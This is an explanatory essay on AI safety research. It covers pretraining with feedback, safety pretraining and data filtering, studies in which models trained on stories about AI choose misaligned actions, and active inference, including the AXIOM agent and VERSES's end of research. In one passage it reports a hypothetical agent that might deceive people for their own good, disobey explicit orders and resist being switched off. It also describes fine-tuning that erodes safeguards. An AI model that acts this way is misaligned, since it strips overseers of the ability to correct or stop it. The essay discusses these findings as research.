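Korbak and colleagues compared pretraining with fine-tuning by switching ordinary models to a PHF objective partway through training. On personal information, a model trained with conditional training from the start had a misalignment score of 0.0013. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.0018 when the switch came halfway through, with about 1.6 billion tokens left, and 0.0023 when it came 90% of the way through.

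The final version of the paper is still inconsistent about how many tokens the last of these runs used. One passage gives 3.3 billion, which is the entire training budget, while the description of the setup gives 300 million and the figures give 330 million. A tenth of the budget is 332 million, so the 3.3 billion is almost certainly a mistake, and Korbak's thesis repeats it. The text also describes early feedback as "two to three times more effective" than the short fine-tuning run, but 0.0023 is only about 1.8 times 0.0013.

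In this experiment, the models that received feedback from early on also saw it on two to ten times as much text. Fine-tuning with labels was also at a disadvantage because adding the two new tokens to a trained model made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the short run. The results support using feedback throughout training, but they don't show whether the same amount of feedback works better early than late.

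The paper also did not compare PHF with RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Those results might be due more to their small models or their tuning than to RLHF, which worked well elsewhere. Korbak treats the methods as complementary. In his view, pretraining with feedback supplies a prior, fine-tuning updates it, and the result becomes the prior for the next stage.

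The preferences were also narrow, since none of the tasks tested honesty or helpfulness. It is less clear how software could score those qualities for billions of sentences. People also disagree about what is good. Korbak cites two studies in which annotators agreed only 68% and 72% of the time, and suggests that training should draw on several moral outlooks.

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus also costs money. Korbak and colleagues reply that the cost is low relative to pretraining, since the reward model can be much smaller than the language model and can run at low numerical precision. They add that Google later got good results on toxicity with PaLM 2 by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

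### Keeping or removing bad text

Evidence from larger models also supports keeping bad text, at least for behaviour. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave the models safety training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which often weakens safeguards, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. A model pretrained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time. A model pretrained on only the safest text complied 43.8% of the time, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request.

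Adding material worked better. Rewriting mildly unsafe pages with explanations of their risks brought compliance down to 33.6%, examples of refusals brought it to 25.1%, and moral lessons in the style of web articles brought it to 20.0%. Maini and colleagues then added a method derived from conditional training. They inserted a warning token at points throughout unsafe passages, and during generation they discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token, which reduced compliance to 8.4%.

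Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum full of abuse. Adding more 4chan text made the models more toxic before any correction, but it also made toxicity easier to pick out in their internal activity. Steering that activity away from toxicity then worked better and did less damage to other abilities. Up to a point, models trained on more toxic text were less toxic after steering. Li and colleagues tested up to 25% toxic text to find where the benefit stops, and they don't recommend using that much.

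Dangerous knowledge seems to behave differently. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including Korbak, removed text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter cut 8.4% of the pretraining documents without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pretraining could. The filter did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such information.

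O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in what the model has to learn. A model can become rude, or willing to help with a crime, from many kinds of text and without precise knowledge, whereas a laboratory technique appears in few documents and is hard to reconstruct without them. Their conjecture fits the results so far. If it is right, conditional training suits unwanted habits better than unwanted facts, because it deliberately trains the model on the bad text.

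### Stories about AI

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or escape. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models pick up such behaviour from this writing. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In two versions, roughly 1% of the data was synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved well in one version and badly in the other.

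They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions below but not like those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
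| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 9% and 6% is large, and it extends to situations that the documents did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad behavior do harm is weaker. Guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly reflect a model with no firm tendency either way. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting over many steps, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. The stories about good behavior lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points.

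### After post-training

The benefit of the well-behaved stories lasted after Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same instruction tuning and direct preference optimisation. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with well-behaved stories. The model trained with extra bad stories also ended up better than the ordinary one, which resembles Li and colleagues' finding about toxicity. Tice and colleagues did not test the long reinforcement learning that now produces reasoning models. Their safety data for post-training mostly covered misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI, so better-targeted post-training might close some of the gap.

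Maini and colleagues found a similar advantage in durability. Safety fine-tuning brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in all their models, but after the mathematics fine-tuning it rose sharply in the model with standard pretraining and only slightly in the others. They also tested warning tokens, and compliance was about 8% when the tokens were used in pretraining and about 30% when they were used only in fine-tuning. This is the closest repeat of the 2023 comparison in a larger model. However, the 8% model also appears to have been trained on the rewritten data, so the tokens may not explain the whole gap.

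These results don't establish that preferences must be introduced at the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, under ordinary sampling, models were safest when interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Starting immediately was best only when warning tokens were used to steer the output. Tice and colleagues found that models given stories about good behavior throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% when the stories were added only in a final 1% of training. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. A developer with an existing model could try it with much less training than starting again would require.

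Laboratories have published little about their own use of such methods. PaLM 2 used control tokens, and by August 2025 several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had said that they filter harmful material from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of these developers gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filtering had worked.

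## Active inference as a route to safer AI

Active inference puts an agent's preferences inside its model of the world, whereas RLHF and conditional training give a language model its preferences from outside, through a reward or a label. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, and his collaborators developed the theory from the mid-2000s to explain how brains perceive and act. Buckley and others have since argued that artificial agents built on it would be easier to inspect and to align with people.

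### How an active-inference agent chooses

An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce observations, o. It also has a distribution p̃(o) that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a creature that puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is then surprising, so the creature puts on a coat.

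To compare plans, the agent predicts what it would observe under each plan π and computes the expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ ln p̃(o) ] − E[ KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

Q stands for the agent's beliefs and predictions, and both averages are over the observations it predicts. A lower score is better. The first term is small when the plan probably leads to preferred observations. The second subtracts the information gain, which is how far the agent expects its beliefs about s to move.

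Suppose a delivery robot gives "on time" a preference of 0.9 and "late" 0.1. It arrives on time on 80% of trips by its usual road, and it has nothing left to learn about that road. A new road is equally likely to be clear or congested. If it is clear, the robot always arrives on time, and if it is congested, the robot arrives on time on half of its trips.

| | Usual road | New road |
|---|---|---|
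| Chance of arriving on time | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Preference term | 0.545 | 0.655 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.216 |
| Expected free energy | 0.545 | 0.439 |

The robot favours the new road because it would learn something from the trip, although it expects to be late more often. In the standard theory, each plan has a probability proportional to exp(−G), so the new road has a probability of 53%, but many programs take the plan with the lowest score. If the robot's preference for punctuality rises to 0.99, the usual road scores 0.929 and the new road 0.943, so the robot stays on the usual road. The preference distribution therefore also sets how much the agent explores.

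Levine describes the information term as a substitute for long-range planning that takes less computation. An ideal planner values information only for the later decisions it improves, whereas an active-inference agent values it directly when looking one step ahead. The preferences and the information term also address an old objection to the theory, that an agent that only avoids surprise would sit in a dark, quiet room.

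### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Much of the Sussex group's work on this comparison dates from 2020. Beren Millidge, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, had spent a year with the group, according to his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021).

Control as inference, the framework behind the Bayesian account of RLHF, leaves the agent's model of the world unchanged and encodes reward in a separate "optimal" event. Active inference instead biases the model itself, so that the agent predicts the observations it wants. Millidge, Seth and colleagues traced the main differences between the two frameworks to this choice in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020). As a result, active inference has an information-gain term, so the robot would try the new road to learn about it. Under control as inference,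 the robot would explore only by acting partly at random, and it would favour places where its sensors give unambiguous readings.

The drawback of this bias, as Millidge and colleagues put it, is that active inference contaminates an accurate model with values, while control as inference keeps the agent's model of the world separate from its goals. They also showed that moving the preferences to a different part of the model turns active inference into control as inference for fully observed problems. Conversely, *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derived an equivalent of active inference from optimal control. So the two frameworks are probably better seen as closely related design choices than as rival theories of agency.

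Advocates often present curiosity as a consequence of the theory: agents minimise free energy, so when they plan they must minimise the free energy they expect. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, showed that this does not follow. They carried the variational free energy into the future with its form unchanged and called the result the free energy of the future:

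FEF(π) = E[ ln Q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s) ]

The expected free energy uses Q(s | π), the belief before the observation, where the free energy of the future uses Q(s | o), the belief after it. This substitution subtracts the information gain. In the robot example, with exact inference, the free energy of the future is just the preference term, so the robot takes the usual road. If the preferences replace the model's likelihood of observations given states, the formula penalizes information gain and the new road's score rises to 0.870. Active inference includes curiosity because someone chose a formula that contains it. Millidge and colleagues did not think this made the term less useful, but it weakens the claim that active inference derives exploration from first principles while reinforcement learning adds it by hand.

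They proposed another objective, the free energy of the expected future, as a "plug-in replacement" for expected free energy. It is the KL divergence of the agent's predicted future from its preferred future. It keeps the information term and needs two models, an accurate one and a biased copy.

But the replacement can change what the agent does. In the robot example, the new objective gives 0.044 for the usual road and 0.092 for the new one, so the robot keeps to the usual road. A road that was always on time would score 0.105, worse than the road that is late one time in five. The new objective treats 0.9 as a frequency to match, whereas expected free energy treats the logarithm of 0.9 as a reward to maximise. Anyone who specifies preferences for such an agent therefore has to know which objective it will use.

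### A test on simulated bodies

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), Tschantz, Millidge, Seth and Buckley built an agent on the new objective. The agent used a set of neural networks to learn a model of its surroundings. It then searched for a sequence of actions with a low score, took the first action and planned again.

In Mountain Car, where the only reward comes at the top of a hill, the agent reached the goal in its first episode and kept reaching it. On average, versions that sought only reward, or that sought uncertain outcomes in a cruder way, explored too little. In Cup Catch, all the agents did about equally well, probably because random movements were enough to find the reward. On two tasks with a simulated running animal, the agent did much better than soft actor-critic, a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm, did after 100 episodes. In a maze with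 no reward, it covered more ground than an agent moving at random.

The Mountain Car result is the best evidence here that information gain helps, because the reward-only version was identical except that it lacked that term. The comparison with soft actor-critic is weaker evidence, because that algorithm doesn't learn a model of the world, and methods that learn one usually need less experience. The agents saw the true state of their surroundings, so the experiments tested curiosity about how the world works but not about hidden facts. Other researchers have also used the objective, including in *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule* (2021).

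### Preferences and beliefs that people can inspect

The safety argument appears most fully in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a VERSES white paper that sets out a plan for networks of agents and people that share parts of their models. Buckley is fifth of its twenty authors, listed under both VERSES and Sussex. The paper doesn't separate his views from his co-authors', and his technical papers on active inference are mostly about objectives and algorithms rather than safety.

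Buckley has also criticised the theory's foundations. With Aguilera, Millidge and Tschantz, he published a technical critique of the free energy principle, the broader claim that self-organising systems behave as if they minimise free energy. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted the results as accurate but denied that they undermine the principle. The safety argument can hold even if they do, because it depends on agents that engineers have built to minimise free energy, whether or not cells and brains do the same.

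In reinforcement learning, a single number, the reward, stands for everything the designer wants. Friston and colleagues would instead give an agent preferences over many outcomes, strict for some and loose for others, and have it balance them. An inspector could in principle read those preferences directly.

But a preference distribution can be wrong in all the ways a reward can. Levine points out that any bounded utility over observations is the logarithm of some goal distribution, up to a constant, so every badly chosen reward of that kind corresponds to an equally bad preference distribution. If the delivery robot's designers forget about pedestrians, writing its preferences as probabilities won't correct the omission. Tschantz and colleagues argue that preference distributions allow goals that a single reward expresses poorly, and an agent can also learn its preferences from data. Both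 are advantages, but learned preferences can also be wrong.

Friston and colleagues call current AI systems largely "black boxes" and propose models that divide the world into explicit states and attach a degree of confidence to each belief. People could query these models and examine their inferences afterwards. VERSES AI went further in its publicity. In its *R&D Overview*, it promised decisions that are "auditable by design" and listed "intrinsic safety" among its aims, and on another page it stated that its safeguards "prevent misalignment". Neither page gives any measurements to support these claims.

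Legibility is easier to promise for small models than for large ones. The white paper concedes that exact probabilistic inference brings "severe computational challenges", and the 2020 agent handled harder tasks by using neural networks, the black boxes that active inference was supposed to avoid. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues suggest using neural networks to speed up some inferences, but expect that using them to represent how the world changes would make a model harder to interpret. VERSES replied that Bayesian models need not copy the structure of deep networks and can learn without the methods used to train those networks.

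Besides size, another difficulty is that an agent's model may mix what the agent expects with what it wants. An auditor who finds a high probability of arriving on time then can't tell whether the agent expects to be on time or wants to be. Keeping an accurate model alongside a biased copy would help, so the 2020 objective looks like the better design for auditing.

### Curiosity and other people's preferences

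Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston but not Buckley, make the fullest case that active inference can help with alignment. They argue that minimizing expected free energy makes an agent cautious, because the agent avoids outcomes it has a low preference for and gathers information before committing to an action. For example, an assistant might ask what a user meant before starting work.

The same curiosity could also be dangerous. Trying an unknown road is harmless, but an agent uncertain about a power grid or a person could learn a lot by interfering with either. The agent also changes the world to fit its preferences, as well as updating its beliefs to fit the world. Millidge and colleagues describe adaptive action as forcing reality to unfold according to those preferences, which is alarming if the preferences are wrong and the agent is powerful.

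There are two good replies. The first is that a strict enough preference outweighs curiosity. One observation can give only limited information about a hidden state, at most ln 2 (about 0.69) for a yes-or-no question, while the penalty for an outcome grows without limit as its preferred probability approaches zero. This works only for dangers that somebody thought to include in the preferences. The second reply is that designers can change the objective. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) suggest that the free energy of the future, which discourages exploration, may suit safety-critical uses better. This change gives up some of the curiosity that made the agent ask questions.

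If each agent's model contains its preferences, an AI that infers a person's model also learns what that person wants. Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being as the logarithm of the probability that the person's own model assigns to what happens to them, and harm as the negative of that quantity. They then sketch an agent whose only preference is for low harm to others, as a version of Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being.

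This definition depends on treating expectations and preferences as the same thing. Someone with chronic pain expects pain but would rather not have it, so an AI that measured well-being by ordinary expectations would misjudge this person's well-being. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, so behaviour alone can't show what someone prefers. A robot that stays on its usual road may care a great deal about punctuality, or may just believe the new road is congested. Da Costa and colleagues expect agents to ask questions and to start with some built-in knowledge of how people think, which would narrow the possibilities.

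They acknowledge that understanding people doesn't make an agent benevolent. A hostile agent could use that understanding to manipulate people, and even a benevolent one might deceive them for their own good. Their agent might also disobey explicit orders when it judged that people would be better off, and might learn to protect itself because it can prevent harm only while it exists. Together, these tendencies could give it a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough.

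Nobody has built the agent they describe. Da Costa and colleagues wrote that the ability to represent other agents with different models "remains to be developed". The white paper's roadmap allowed two years for "sympathetic" AI that takes its users' perspective, and one year for a stage it equated with artificial general intelligence. Both periods have passed. The white paper was more cautious about society, warning that biased data would still produce biased systems and that regulation and social policy would probably be necessary.

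### AXIOM

The main technical test of these ideas is *AXIOM* (2025), a game-playing agent by Conor Heins, Toon Van de Maele and colleagues, mostly at VERSES. Buckley is the last of its fourteen authors. AXIOM has no neural networks and doesn't learn by gradient descent. It consists of four mixture models, each of which explains data by assigning it to one of several simple clusters:

- The slot model groups the pixels of each frame into objects.
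- The identity model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- The transition model holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- The recurrent model predicts which motion and what reward come next, given the player's action and the nearest object.

When no existing cluster explains a new observation well, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it tries to merge clusters, which lets it generalise. For example, after losing points when a ball passed the bottom of the screen in several places, it can learn that a ball passing anywhere along the bottom edge loses points. It plans by predicting the results of different action sequences and scoring them by expected free energy.

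The team also made the benchmark, Gameworld 10k. It has ten games with plain coloured shapes, and an agent gets 10,000 steps to learn each one. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a model of the world, and DreamerV3, which uses neural networks to learn such a model. The table gives each agent's total reward, averaged over ten runs, and includes a version of AXIOM without the information-gain term.

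| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

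AXIOM had the best average of the three main agents in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and tied for best in two. It came last in Cross and Drive, although the paper's text describes it as equal or better in every game. The baselines improved when given more than 10,000 steps, so the result is about how fast the agents learn.

AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But planning took AXIOM another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step, depending on how many futures it simulated. BBF does no planning, so it was roughly two to four times as fast overall.

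The last column is awkward for active inference, because removing information gain raised AXIOM's average in eight games. Without it, AXIOM beat both baselines in nine. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the improvement in Drive is clear. The team explains that curiosity sometimes led the agent to places that were informative but where it lost points. This is a harmless version of the hazardous exploration problem. AXIOM's advantage seems to come mostly from its built-in assumptions about objects and from merging clusters.

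The results on legibility are more encouraging. The researchers could plot where on the screen AXIOM predicted it would gain or lose points, and read its predicted futures as the positions and colours of objects. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and its score dipped. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see why, and its performance recovered when they set it to identify objects by shape alone. The games were simple, though, and people had designed the assumptions that made the model readable. VERSES had said it would test its methods on a standard set of Atari games, but the paper left Atari to future work.

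AXIOM tests an agent's efficiency and legibility, but not its alignment. The agent's goal was the game score, which was also what the researchers wanted, and it had no human preferences to infer. A more direct test of alignment would give the agent a subtly wrong goal and check whether people inspecting its model found the mistake before the agent did damage.

### The end of research at VERSES

VERSES, where Buckley directed machine learning, also employed many of his coauthors. Its finances failed within about a year of AXIOM. In January 2026, when its shares were worth about C$14 million in total, the company announced that it was cutting its staff by about half (VERSES AI, *VERSES Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market*, 2026). Some executives deferred their salaries.

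In February the board appointed an interim chief executive, David Scott, who later said there were "extreme liquidity constraints" at the time. VERSES AI tried for four months to raise money, merge or sell assets, without success. On 18 June it announced that it would end its AI research and development, citing limited capital, market conditions, the state of its products and the time it would need to earn revenue. Friston resigned as chief science officer, and the announcement gave no reason. The president and the chief technology officer also resigned, after disputes with the board, including over unpaid wages.

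A company can run out of money even if its theory is right, and none of the stated reasons for the collapse was a scientific failure. The collapse is at most weak evidence that active inference was far from a product that customers or investors would pay for. It does make the safety case harder to test, because the company that made the strongest claims stopped its research before showing that they held beyond simple games. The team published the code for AXIOM and Gameworld, so other researchers can continue the work.
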